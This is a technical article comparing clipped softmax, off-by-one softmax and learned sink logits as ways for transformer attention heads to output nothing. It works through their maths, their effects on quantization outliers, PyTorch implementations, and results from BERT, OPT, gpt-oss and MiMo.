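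Liao and Monz suspect that input length is the cause. Every training sequence had 128 tokens, whereas GLUE examples vary in length and are often much shorter. With γ fixed at −0.025, a head that weights all tokens equally outputs zero only if there are at least 41 of them. In a text of 32 tokens, each weight is 0.031, which exceeds the cut-off of 0.024, and the clipped weights add up to 0.225. A head that has learned to output nothing by spreading its attention evenly therefore adds to the residual stream when the text is short.

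To test this without fine-tuning, they cut Wikipedia text into pieces of different lengths and measured how often the model filled in a hidden word correctly:

| Length of text | Standard | Clipped | Clipped, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 96 | 67.2% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 48 | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 57.0% | 57.6% |

The clipped model is ahead at its training length but falls behind as the text gets shorter. A smaller BERT trained at 256 tokens showed the same pattern more strongly, with 48.0% against 52.6% at 32 tokens.

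The last column belongs to their proposed repair, normalized clipped softmax. It recalculates γ for each text length $n$ so that a quantity β stays constant:

$$\zeta + (n-1)\,\gamma = \beta$$

The left side is the sum of the stretched weights before clipping. Liao and Monz derive the formula by assuming that clipping removes nothing, which cannot be true at their setting of β = −2.175 because clipped weights are never negative. The formula is still a sensible way to choose γ, since it keeps the cut-off at roughly three times the even share for any length.

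This raised the average GLUE score from 68.2 to 73.8, which recovers about two fifths of the loss. In the hidden-word test it recovered only 0.6 of the 2.4 points lost at 32 tokens. Length therefore seems to explain some of the loss, but not most of it. The scores for single tasks also suggest that length matters, since clipping lowered the score by only 2.3 points on SST-2, which consists of short sentences from film reviews.

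Liao and Monz also report that the normalized version is less sensitive to the training length. A small BERT trained on 256 tokens had a W8A8 perplexity of 6.45 with the normalized version and 9.28 with the original. But at a fixed length the two formulas are almost the same. If both models used the stated settings, γ was −0.01245 in one and −0.0125 in the other, so the difference in perplexity is more likely due to variation between training runs than to the normalization.

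### Clipping under a causal mask

The same length problem may explain why clipped softmax failed on OPT. Under a causal mask, the token at position $t$ can attend to only $t$ tokens, so the length changes with position. Liao and Monz consider this the main reason for the failure. The arithmetic that follows is derived from the formula and was not tested in the 2023 experiments.

Even weights at position $t$ are $1/t$ each. With ζ = 1 and γ = −α/T, the clipped weights add up to

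$$1-\frac{(t-1)\,\alpha}{T}$$

until this reaches zero, which happens at position $1+T/\alpha$. At the first position the sum is always one, whatever γ is, so the first token can never abstain. With OPT's α of 12 and 512 tokens, a head at position 10 that spreads its attention evenly still has a total weight of 0.79. Only from position 44 on does an even spread give zero. With an α of 4, at the top of the range that suited BERT, it takes until position 129, or a quarter of the text. With α = 1 it never happens.

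Heads at early positions would therefore still need a sink, and training would still favor one. A larger α helps the early positions but hurts the late ones, where at α = 12 a token needs nearly 12 times an even share of the attention to have any influence. The table for OPT is consistent with this tradeoff. Perplexity is best at α = 4 and gets worse at 8 and 12, while the maximum norm is lowest at 8 and 12.

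If this is right, a cut-off that depends on the token's position should work better. Liao and Monz trained OPT-125m with their normalized version, using the token's position as $n$. Perplexity was 15.86 and W8A8 perplexity was 18.33, both much lower than with ordinary clipping. The W8A8 figure was also lower than the standard model's 21.18. Liao and Monz took the figures for ordinary clipping and the standard model from the 2023 paper rather than from new runs.

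The experiment is a weak test because it changed the strength of the clipping as well as its scaling. For OPT, the researchers set β to 0.9, which puts the cut-off at about a tenth of the even share. Matching an α of 12 would have required a β near −11. With β at 0.9, even weights still add up to 0.9 after clipping, so a head still cannot output nothing without a sink, and the maximum norm remained high at 241. Perplexity may have been good because the clipping had very little effect. On OPT-350m, Liao and Monz found that the 8-bit result was significantly worse than with standard softmax, and they recommend the method only for models like BERT and for small causal models.

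Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their function, Elastic-Softmax, does not stretch the softmax output. It adds an offset, usually negative, and replaces anything below zero with zero:

$$w_{ij} = \max\!\Big(0,\ a_{ij} + \frac{\tau}{i}\Big)$$

Each head learns its own τ, and $i$ is the position of the token that attends. At τ = −1 the offset equals the even share, so a head with even weights outputs nothing at any position, including the first. They trained causal models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with a length of 512, and varied only the offset:

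| Offset | Validation loss | Total attention weight left | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard softmax) | 2.62 | 100% | 5.46% |
| τ, learned from 0, same at all positions | 2.75 | 17% | 1.66% |
| τ/i, learned from 0 | 2.65 | 41% | 4.15% |
| τ/i, learned from −1 | 2.64 | 40% | 0.18% |
| −1/i, fixed | 2.67 | 44% | 0.54% |

The second and third rows differ only in the division by position, which reduces the excess loss over standard softmax from 0.13 (about 14% higher perplexity) to 0.03. This is good evidence that a uniform cut-off works poorly in causal models. Every version still has a higher loss than standard softmax. Fu and colleagues did not measure kurtosis or 8-bit perplexity, so we don't know whether position-dependent clipping removes outliers in a causal model.

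The starting value of τ also matters. When τ started at 0, heads formed a sink early in training and largely kept it, whereas starting at −1 almost prevented the sink. In the trained model, the offsets were far below zero in the first layer and stayed close to −1 in layers 2 to 17.

### Training at high learning rates

Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) also tried clipped softmax as a way to keep training from diverging, meaning that the loss shoots up and does not recover. Very large logits can cause this. In *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, they deliberately made a model with 830 million parameters diverge by raising the learning rate step by step. The standard model trained normally at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With clipped softmax, it trained at 0.008 and diverged at 0.02, the next value they tried.

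That gain is small, and halving all the logits achieved the same. Applying layer normalization to queries and keys kept training stable up to 0.04. Rybakov and colleagues measured perplexity only for methods that passed that level, so the study does not show how clipping affected quality.

They used ζ = 1.03 and γ = −0.03, the values from BERT's hyperparameter table, but with sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 128, which corresponds to an α of about 123. This could have considerably harmed performance. At the end of such a sequence, a token gets zero weight unless its softmax probability is more than a hundred times the uniform value of 1/4,096, so no head can read from more than 35 tokens at once.

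### Later uses

Since 2025, clipped softmax has appeared in research mainly as a baseline for newer methods. In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied it to three causal models, so their results are relevant to the OPT problem. Their models use attention residuals, in which each layer receives a softmax-weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. They converted existing models to this design with 500 steps of further training.

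| Model | Softmax | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Standard | 8.98 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 30.2 |
| | Clipped | 9.05 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Standard | 10.57 | 74.8 | 93.0 | 36.6 |
| | Clipped | 10.37 | 14.2 | 3.0 | 21.4 |
| Phi-4 | Standard | 11.21 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 1,177 |
| | Clipped | 11.43 | 24.5 | 4.8 | 23.1 |

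Clipping clearly helped all three models, so it can work with a causal mask. But in the two smaller models, the outliers came from the new design. The original LLaMA-3.2-1B, without attention residuals, had a maximum norm of 4.7 by the same measure and a W8A8 perplexity of 9.51, better than the clipped version. The original Qwen3-0.6B had a perplexity of 11.18, about half that of the clipped model. Clipping repaired part of the damage that an unusual architecture did to these two models, which doesn't show that it improves an ordinary causal model.

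The Qwen3 figures also show that outlier measures can be poor predictors of how well a model performs in 8-bit form. An off-by-one version of the same model had nearly the same kurtosis and maximum norm as the clipped version, but its W8A8 perplexity was 10.60, compared with 21.4 for the clipped version. Liao and Monz had noticed the same mismatch in OPT. Adding clipping to the off-by-one softmax lowered Qwen3's perplexity only slightly further, to 10.44.

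Surveys tend to describe the method more favourably than the experiments justify. Su and colleagues credit it with much smaller outliers and unchanged task performance, which is true of BERT before fine-tuning but not of OPT. They also attribute part of the effect to limiting the largest attention weights, but clipping at one made no difference in BERT. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes clipped softmax more simply, as a direct way for a head to give every position zero weight.

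Clipping is also awkward to combine with fast attention software such as the widely used FlashAttention, which saves memory by processing the tokens in blocks and never storing a complete row of weights. Clipping needs the final weights, whose denominator is complete only after the last block. Fu and colleagues therefore list their own clipped variants as needing two passes over the tokens, while standard softmax needs one. In September 2026, Wang tested off-by-one softmax, sink logits and sink tokens as ways to let heads abstain in models of up to 350 million parameters, but did not test clipping.

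## Off-by-one softmax

Clipped softmax allows a head to output nothing when its logits are nearly equal. Off-by-one softmax, also called softmax1 or softmax-1, does so when the logits are low. It adds 1 to the denominator and changes nothing else. For one token's attention logits $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(x_j)}$$

The weights always add up to less than one. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11, and the weights are 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, or 0.92 in total. If all three logits fall by ten, the exponentials sum to only 0.0005, and the total weight is also about 0.0005. With the values 4, −2 and 1 from the earlier example, the head's output drops from 2.07 to 0.001. Ordinary softmax gives 2.26 in both cases.

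### The 1 as an empty slot

Since exp(0) = 1, the new denominator is that of an ordinary softmax with one more logit, equal to 0. If the extra entry has a value vector of zero, the ordinary attention formula over all $n+1$ entries gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{0}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}\,v_i \;+\; \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}\cdot 0 \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

which is exactly the off-by-one output. The extra entry is an empty slot. It belongs to no token, and weight placed on it adds nothing to the residual stream.

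With two tokens at logits −1 and −2, the tokens get weights of 0.245 and 0.090, or 0.335 in total, and the slot gets the other 0.665. Ordinary softmax gave the same three weights to the logits 2, 1 and 0, because the slot's logit of 0 and the token logits of −1 and −2 are those logits shifted down by two. The largest weight now goes to the slot instead of a token. With five tokens at logits 1 to 5, the slot gets only 0.004 and the tokens share 0.996, so a head with good matches behaves almost as it does with ordinary softmax.

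Xiao and colleagues call this arrangement a "Zero Sink", an extra token whose key and value are all zeros. The zero key's dot product with any query is zero, so its logit is always 0. *ReLIC* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for embodied agents, treats the Zero Sink as a special case of giving each attention layer its own learned extra key and value.

The zeros have to enter each layer after the matrices that produce the keys and values. Placing a vector of zeros at the start of the input works only if the model adds no positional vector or other bias to it, because otherwise it would no longer be zero in the next layer.

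### The same function as a gate

Let $S=\sum_j \exp(x_j)$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $w_i$ by $S$ separates the formula into two factors:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{S}\cdot\frac{S}{1+S}$$

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is the same for every token, so the head's output is the standard output multiplied by one number between 0 and 1. That number is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, applied to the logarithm of $S$:

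$$\frac{S}{1+S}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log S}}=\sigma(\log S)$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves a more general identity, in which a learned number replaces the slot's fixed logit of 0. In the off-by-one version, the gate equals $1/2$ when $S=1$ and increases with the logits.

This is where shift invariance disappears. Lowering every logit by $c$ multiplies $S$ by $e^{-c}$. The tokens keep the same weights relative to one another, but their total weight becomes

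$$\frac{e^{-c}S}{1+e^{-c}S}\;\le\; e^{-c}S$$

If no value vector is longer than $V$, the output's length is at most $V e^{-c}S$. The output can therefore shrink toward zero without any one token dominating, as Luo and colleagues point out in their version of this argument.

With off-by-one softmax, the attention weights depend on the absolute level of the logits. Fifty relevant tokens with logits of 3 share 99.9% of the weight equally, but if the context instead held fifty irrelevant tokens with logits of −10, they would share only 0.2%. Clipped softmax gives the tokens the same weights in both cases.

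To use this freedom, a head has to be able to move all its logits together. It can do so if the keys have a component in common. Suppose that each key is $k_j=\bar k+r_j$, where $\bar k$ is the average key and $r_j$ is what is particular to token $j$. The logit then has two parts:

$$\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}=\frac{q\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}+\frac{q\cdot r_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The first part of the score is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in ordinary softmax and gives training no signal to adjust it. In off-by-one softmax, it sets the head's total attention weight, which falls toward zero when the query points away from the average key.

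An ordinary head with an attention sink already contains a similar gate. Suppose that the first token is the sink and its value vector is close to zero. The weight left for the other tokens is then

$$1-a_1=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ge 2}e^{x_j}-x_1\Big)$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives implicit gates for ordinary attention and for attention with an added sink term. An ordinary head has to use a real token's logit, $x_1$, as the gate's threshold, and that logit depends on the token's key and on the query. The empty slot in off-by-one softmax sets the threshold to 0 without using a token.

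The gate reduces all the weights by the same proportion, so it cannot remove one distracting token without reducing the others. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) criticises sink terms in the denominator for giving only limited control over the weights. The gate also never closes completely, because an exponential is never zero.

### How the number of tokens changes the gate

$S$ is a sum, so it grows with the number of tokens a head can attend to. If $n$ tokens all have the logit $x$, the slot gets $1/(1+ne^{x})$ of the weight. For the slot to get 99%, the logits must be

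$$x=-\ln 99-\ln n$$

| Tokens in view | Weight on the slot if all logits are 0 | Logit at which the slot gets 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −4.6 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −6.9 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | −16.1 |

A head that can attend to 1,000 tokens and has logits around zero therefore behaves almost exactly like a standard head. For it to output almost nothing, the logits must average about −11.5, or less if they vary, because the highest ones contribute most to the sum. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the average must be about −13.5.

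A head that has learned to output almost nothing at one text length can also fail to do so at a longer one. If every token has a logit of −11.5, the tokens together get 1% of the weight when there are 1,000 of them but about 50% when there are 100,000. With clipped softmax and a fixed γ, this failure occurs when the text gets shorter instead.

Off-by-one softmax also shrinks the attention output at early positions, which is a problem for short texts. Under a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is its logit. If all logits are 0, the first token's attention output is half what it would be in a standard head, the second's is two thirds and the tenth's is ten elevenths. But a low logit also lets the head output almost nothing at the first token, which clipped softmax never allows.

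This also makes the start of training gentler than strong clipping does. A new model has logits near zero, so its heads behave almost like standard heads except at the first few positions, and none starts out switched off.

### A numerically stable implementation

Exponentials easily grow too large for a computer's number format. The usual remedy, which Weights & Biases' *Training Tiny Llamas for Fun—and Science* explains, is to subtract the largest logit from all of them first. In ordinary softmax this changes nothing, because the function is shift-invariant. In off-by-one softmax, the 1 has to shrink or grow along with the other terms. If $m$ is the largest logit, multiplying the numerator and denominator by $e^{-m}$ gives

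$$w_i=\frac{e^{x_i-m}}{e^{-m}+\sum_j e^{x_j-m}}$$

so the 1 becomes exp(−m). Leaving it as 1 is an easy mistake with serious consequences. After the subtraction the largest exponential is 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the tokens always get at least half the weight. The function is then shift-invariant again, and the head cannot abstain by lowering its logits. For the logits −1 and −2 the total would be 0.578 instead of 0.335, and for 1 to 5 it would be 0.611 instead of 0.996.

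Very low logits cause another problem, because exp(−m) becomes huge when $m$ is strongly negative. In the 16-bit format known as half precision, whose largest number is 65,504, exp(11.5) is already too large, and −11.5 is the level at which a head with 1,000 tokens abstains. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about −88. The weights would correctly come out as zero, but the gradient could become undefined. Including the slot's own logit of 0 when looking for the maximum avoids this, since $m$ is then never negative:

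```python
def softmax1(x):
    m = x.max(dim=-1, keepdim=True).values.clamp(min=0)
    e = torch.exp(x - m)
    return e / (torch.exp(-m) + e.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True))
```

Some softmax code adds a tiny constant, such as a millionth, to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This does not let a head output nothing, a possibility one early reader of Miller's post raised. After the largest logit is subtracted from every logit, the denominator is at least 1, so the constant has almost no effect, however low the original logits were.

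Replacing the 1 in the denominator with another positive constant $c$ gives the empty slot a logit of $\ln c$. Weights & Biases used $c=0.001$, which gives a logit of about −6.9, for a Llama-style model with 110 million parameters after training diverged quickly with $c=1$.

Off-by-one softmax suits fast attention software better than clipping does. FlashAttention already keeps a running sum of exponentials as it processes the tokens. Off-by-one softmax adds one term to that sum, so it doesn't require a second pass.

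### Miller's argument

Evan Miller proposed the function in a July 2023 blog post called "Attention Is Off By One". He accepted the explanation of outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues had published a month earlier, but proposed a different fix. He considered the sum-to-one constraint a bug that researchers had overlooked for more than eight years.

Miller first thought of calling the function "ghostmax", after the extra zero entry in the logits and the zero vector that goes with it. He named the resulting mechanism QuietAttention. He recognised that the extra 1 slightly reduces the output even when a head finds good matches, but expected the model's normalization to make up for that.

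His main prediction was that the new function would "resolve the outlier feedback loop", and he wrote that he was "99.44% sure" of it. If he was right, models would lose less accuracy when stored at low bit widths. An early software implementation listed on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, likewise describes the supposed bug as making models harder to compress and deploy. The expected benefit was therefore better performance after compression, not lower perplexity at full precision. Testing this would require training a model with the new function from the start.

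Miller reported no experiments and took his evidence about outliers from the Qualcomm study. He applied its figure of 97% for outliers at whitespace and punctuation to large language models in general, although the study measured it in BERT-base.

Only part of the prediction follows from the mathematics. An empty slot gives heads another way to abstain, but that doesn't imply that the pressure toward extreme values disappears. For a standard head to leave only 1% of its weight for 1,000 ordinary tokens, the sink's logit has to be about 11.5 higher than theirs. With an empty slot, the tokens' logits have to be about 11.5 below zero, so the required gap is the same. The weights also never reach exactly zero, so training can keep pushing the logits down. If this continued pressure were the whole cause of outliers, as the last step of Bondarenko and colleagues' hypothesis suggests, off-by-one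 softmax would not remove that cause.

The better argument for Miller's prediction is that a head can open a gap between the empty slot and the tokens without making any single token extreme. A sink token has to stand out from all the others, and a large activation is a convenient way to achieve this. The empty slot is already separate from the tokens, so the head only has to lower all their logits, which it can do through the component that the keys share. Whether trained models do this is an empirical question, and Kaul and colleagues later disputed Miller's premise, arguing that outliers and first-token attention have separate causes.

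### Earlier versions in software

The function already existed in PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, as an attention module option called `add_zero_attn`, which is off by default. An older manual page for *MultiheadAttention* lists the option, and fairseq, Meta's library for sequence models, has one with the same name.

The code, which Weights & Biases reproduce, appends a row of zeros to each head's keys and another to its values. It then widens the attention mask by one column so every token can attend to the new entry, whatever else is masked. The ordinary softmax then includes an extra logit of 0, which gives the same result as adding 1 to the denominator. PyTorch's one-line description mentions the zeros but not that they let a head output nothing.

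The same module's `add_bias_kv` option appends a learned key and value instead of zeros, which makes it a forerunner of the general form in *ReLIC*.

Google's Flaxformer library had a version closer in purpose to Miller's. About two years before Miller's post, the library already contained a softmax with "an additional virtual logit equal to zero". According to the documentation, this is equivalent to adding one to the denominator and allows a model "to attend to nothing". The library kept the function for compatibility with some previously trained models, so Google had evidently trained models with it.

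### First objections

In the long online discussion that followed Miller's post, several programmers and machine-learning researchers doubted that heads needed a new way to output nothing. They argued that if a head gives all tokens similar logits, it returns a plain average of the value vectors, and the average of many unrelated vectors is short. For example, the average of $n$ orthogonal vectors of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.03 for 1,024 tokens.

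Another reader replied that a network has trouble keeping so many logits equal, and that averaging fails on short texts. With two tokens, each gets half the weight, and the average still has a length of 0.71. The argument also depends on the value vectors being unrelated. If every pair has a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the length of the average is

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Even a modest similarity of 0.1 keeps this above 0.31, no matter how many tokens there are. Sinks are also common in trained models, which suggests that averaging is not good enough, since a head that could abstain by averaging would gain little from forming a sink.

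An output of zero avoids the problems with the sceptics' second alternative, which was for the model to shrink the value vectors or correct the head's output in the feed-forward layer. Every query in a head reads the same value vector for a given token, so shrinking that vector reduces the token's contribution even to queries for which it is relevant. The feed-forward layer runs after the head has added its output to the residual stream, so it would have to compute what was added and subtract it. A head that outputs zero leaves the stream unchanged, so no correction is needed.

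One commenter made a more serious objection about long sequences. Roughly random queries and keys have dot products near zero, so with 2,000 tokens the denominator is already about 2,000, and increasing it to 2,001 makes no real difference. Someone replied that training could push all the logits far below zero, since this would now have a benefit. The commenter doubted this, because weight decay would keep queries and keys short. If they had length 1, no dot product could be lower than −1, and the exponentials would still sum to at least 735.

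That limit rests on an unrealistic assumption about length. To put 99% of the weight on the slot, a head with 2,000 tokens in view needs logits of about −12.2. With 64-dimensional queries and keys, a typical coordinate must have a magnitude of about 1.2 if the query points directly away from all the keys, or about 1.7 if the cosine similarity is only −0.5. These magnitudes are ordinary. It is harder to make all the irrelevant keys point at least partly away from the query, and the objection is right that the 1 has little effect until the model learns this arrangement.

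Readers who knew the PyTorch option objected to the word "bug". Some recalled trying the trick years earlier and seeing little benefit, which would explain why hardly anyone used it. The reply was that they had probably looked at the model's accuracy, not at outliers or performance after quantization, which few people cared about then. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion produced measurements from those earlier models. The option's existence disproves Miller's claim that everyone had overlooked the idea, but it doesn't show whether his prediction was correct.

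Others complained that Miller had published a confident prediction without testing it, when anyone could train a small GPT-style model on a home graphics card in an afternoon. One reader who had tried this found it hard to get a conclusive result. A proper comparison would need several training runs, a good test of quantization and models large enough to have the problem. Some readers cited Dettmers and colleagues to put that size at several billion parameters, while others replied that the same researchers had found outliers in models with as few as 125 million.

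## Learned sink logits in gpt-oss and later models

Off-by-one softmax fixes the empty slot's logit at 0, so every head has to adapt its attention logits to that level. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with downloadable weights, in which each head learns the slot's logit instead. This number is the head's sink logit, $b$, and the attention weights are

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

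Setting $b=0$ gives back off-by-one softmax. As $b$ falls toward minus infinity, the extra term disappears and the formula becomes ordinary softmax.

### The sink logit as a threshold

The gate identity for off-by-one softmax still holds, with $b$ in place of 0. The weights on real tokens add up to

$$\sigma\Big(\log\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}-b\Big)$$

The logarithm measures how well the tokens in view match the query overall. When it equals $b$, the tokens together get half the weight and the slot gets the rest.

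In half of gpt-oss's layers, a head can attend to 128 tokens. If all their logits are 0, their exponentials sum to 128. The logarithm of 128 is 4.85, so a $b$ of 4.85 splits the weight equally between the slot and the tokens. The table shows the total weight on the tokens for three values of $b$.

| Logits of the 128 tokens | b = 0 | b = 4.85 | b = 9.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −4.6 | 56% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
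| All 0 | 99% | 50% | 1.0% |
| One at 8, the rest 0 | 99.97% | 96% | 20% |
| One at 12, the rest 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 93% |

The sink logit $b$ must still be about 9.4 above the token logits to leave the tokens only 1% of the weight. With $b$ at 9.45, the token logits can stay at 0 instead of falling to −9.4, but a matching token then needs a logit of about 9.4 to bring the tokens' total weight up to one half.

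Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^b$ shows that a sink logit is the same as subtracting $b$ from every token's logit in off-by-one softmax:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}-b)}{1+\sum_k\exp(s_{ik}-b)}$$

A head could produce this offset from its queries and keys, but gpt-oss rotates both by angles that depend on a token's position, so the offset would generally vary with the distance between tokens. A separate number avoids this. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds trainable gates to a frozen gpt-oss model to protect it from instructions hidden in its input. It notes that a gate that adds the same constant to every token's logit moves weight to or from the slot, but if the gate also adds that constant to $b$, the weights stay the same.

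The sink logit is the same for every token in every text, so a head that should act on verbs and abstain on commas can do so only if a comma's query matches every key poorly. The gate also depends only on the sum of the exponentials. It therefore has nearly the same value for a single token with a logit of 4.85 among 127 very poor matches as for 128 tokens with logits of 0. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* interprets $b$ as a threshold that lets concentrated logits through and suppresses diffuse ones, which is only partly right for this reason.

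A fixed $b$ also doesn't suit every text length. In a layer with a 128-token window, the number of visible tokens stops growing after the 128th position, so a given $b$ sets the same threshold from then on. The other layers of gpt-oss can attend to as many as 131,072 tokens. If all of those have a logit of 0, the sink needs a $b$ of 11.8 to get half the weight. A $b$ of 4.85, which is enough to balance 128 such tokens, gets it only 0.1%.

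### The design in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the mechanism in a single sentence. Each head has a learned bias in its softmax denominator, similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, which "enables the attention mechanism to ...". The sentence cites a reference for each of the two similar methods. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* says that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to the 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues, one of whom wrote the piece. This slightly overstates the attribution, since OpenAI claims only a similarity and gives off-by-one attention equal credit.

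The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so it has 2,304 sink logits among its 116.8 billion parameters. The smaller model has 24 layers, also with 64 heads each, and 1,536 sink logits. In both models, layers with a 128-token attention window alternate with layers that attend to the whole text.

The windowed layers may explain the design, although OpenAI doesn't give a reason for it. The first token, the usual sink, leaves the window after 128 tokens, while the empty slot remains available wherever the window is. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that once the first token is outside the window, the architecture forces its attention to zero, so the zero doesn't show whether the head still needs a sink.

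OpenAI published no ablation comparing models trained with and without the sink logits. It also didn't report the learned values of $b$ or explain why it preferred a learned number to Miller's fixed 1. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the sink logits help the models tolerate 4-bit storage by preventing outlier activations, but OpenAI doesn't make this connection in the model card. The 4-bit format applies to the weights of the feed-forward experts, and OpenAI continued training with those weights in that format, so the models could adapt to the rounding. Their good performance at 4 bits is therefore weak evidence about outlier activations.

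### Sink tokens and learned keys

Several other methods add an entry to the softmax, and papers often call all of them "attention sinks". They differ in how the entry gets its logit and in what it adds to the head's output.

| Method | Logit of the extra entry | Value vector | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one softmax | 0 | Zero | Nothing extra |
| Sink logit | $b$ | Zero | One number per head |
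| Learned key bias | $q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d$ | Zero | One key per head |
| Learned key and value | $q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d$ | Learned | One key and one value per head |
| Sink token | $q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt d$ | Computed by each layer | One extra input vector |

With a learned key or a sink token, the extra entry's logit depends on the query, so it can be higher for some tokens than for others. MIT HAN Lab argues that this makes a sink token potentially more expressive than OpenAI's scalar. The advantage may be small, because with a scalar, a query can still shift weight to the extra entry by having lower dot products with all the keys. Without positional rotation, subtracting $k'$ from every real key makes off-by-one softmax give exactly the same weights as adding an extra key $k'$ with a value of zero.

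Gu and colleagues found that an extra key acted as a sink, attracting a lot of attention, even when they trained only one of its coordinates. But each head needed its own extra key. When all the heads in a layer shared the same learned one, the sink moved back to the first token.

MIT HAN Lab also cites the small number of parameters as an advantage of OpenAI's design. The design does use fewer parameters than a learned key per head, which would require 147,456 in gpt-oss-120b because each key has 64 numbers. But a sink token needs only one vector as wide as the residual stream, which in gpt-oss would be 2,880 numbers, hardly more than the 2,304 sink logits. The practical difference is that a sink token takes up a place in the input, and the software has to keep it visible in every window.

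A sink logit has no value vector, so weight on the slot cannot add a learned constant to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers this as a possible reason why gpt-oss still has first-token sinks. The limitation is less strict than it sounds. According to Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, the model by default adds a learned bias $c$ to every value vector. If $p$ is the slot's weight and $u_j$ is the rest of token $j$'s value vector, the head's output is

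$$\sum_j w_{ij}(u_j+c)=\sum_j w_{ij}u_j+(1-p)\,c$$

In an ordinary head the weights sum to one, so the second term is always $c$. Here the term shrinks as the slot gains weight, so the head can vary how much of the learned constant $c$ it adds, but only by changing its total attention to real tokens.

### Implementation

The direct method appends $b$ to each row of logits as an extra column, applies ordinary softmax and then drops that column:

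```python
def attend(scores, v, b):        # scores: heads x queries x keys; b: heads
    col = b.view(-1, 1, 1).expand(-1, scores.size(1), 1)
    w = torch.cat([scores, col], dim=-1).softmax(dim=-1)
    return w[..., :-1] @ v       # drop the slot's weight, do not rescale
```

The causal mask and the window apply to the logits before this step, so they never mask the sink slot. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would restore ordinary softmax.

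This code stores every attention weight. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by doing the whole calculation in one program. For each query, FlashAttention keeps the largest logit so far, a sum of exponentials relative to it and a weighted sum of value vectors. The kernel can include a sink logit by changing only the starting values, to $b$ for the largest logit, 1 for the sum of exponentials and zero for the weighted sum.

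A kernel without this option can still produce the right answer if it returns the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, because the software can then multiply each query's ordinary attention output by the gate $\sigma(\log\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}-b)$. Hugging Face uses this correction with PyTorch's Flex Attention, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* proposes it for FlashAttention.

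Hugging Face's gpt-oss code does not work with SDPA, PyTorch's standard attention function. Hugging Face says this is because sink logits require access to all the attention logits before the softmax. Applying the sink as a gate would require only one extra number per query, but SDPA returns only the finished output.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* says existing implementations are slow because they are unfused, and cites gpt-oss as the example. That cannot be true of OpenAI's training, because OpenAI reports that it used FlashAttention algorithms, but it may be true of some public code for running the models.

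### Which models adopted it

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) gives the most detailed case for sink logits. The model has 309 billion parameters, with 39 layers that attend only to a 128-token window and nine that attend to the whole text. Earlier work had found that relying this heavily on short windows harms a model. Xiaomi adopts OpenAI's formula so that heads can give little or no attention to the available tokens, but notes that researchers still debate why this works.

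Xiaomi tested the choice by training 32-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens each. The scores are percentages on tests of general knowledge (MMLU, TriviaQA), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (GSM8K, MATH).

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
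| Mostly 128-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Adding the sink logit improved four of the five scores, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, and left GSM8K unchanged. This is good evidence that sink logits help when most layers have short windows. It doesn't show whether they help a model with full attention, because Xiaomi did not train a full-attention model with sink logits. Xiaomi also reports no results on long texts or complex reasoning for the version without sink logits, so the good results on those tests could come from the windows alone.

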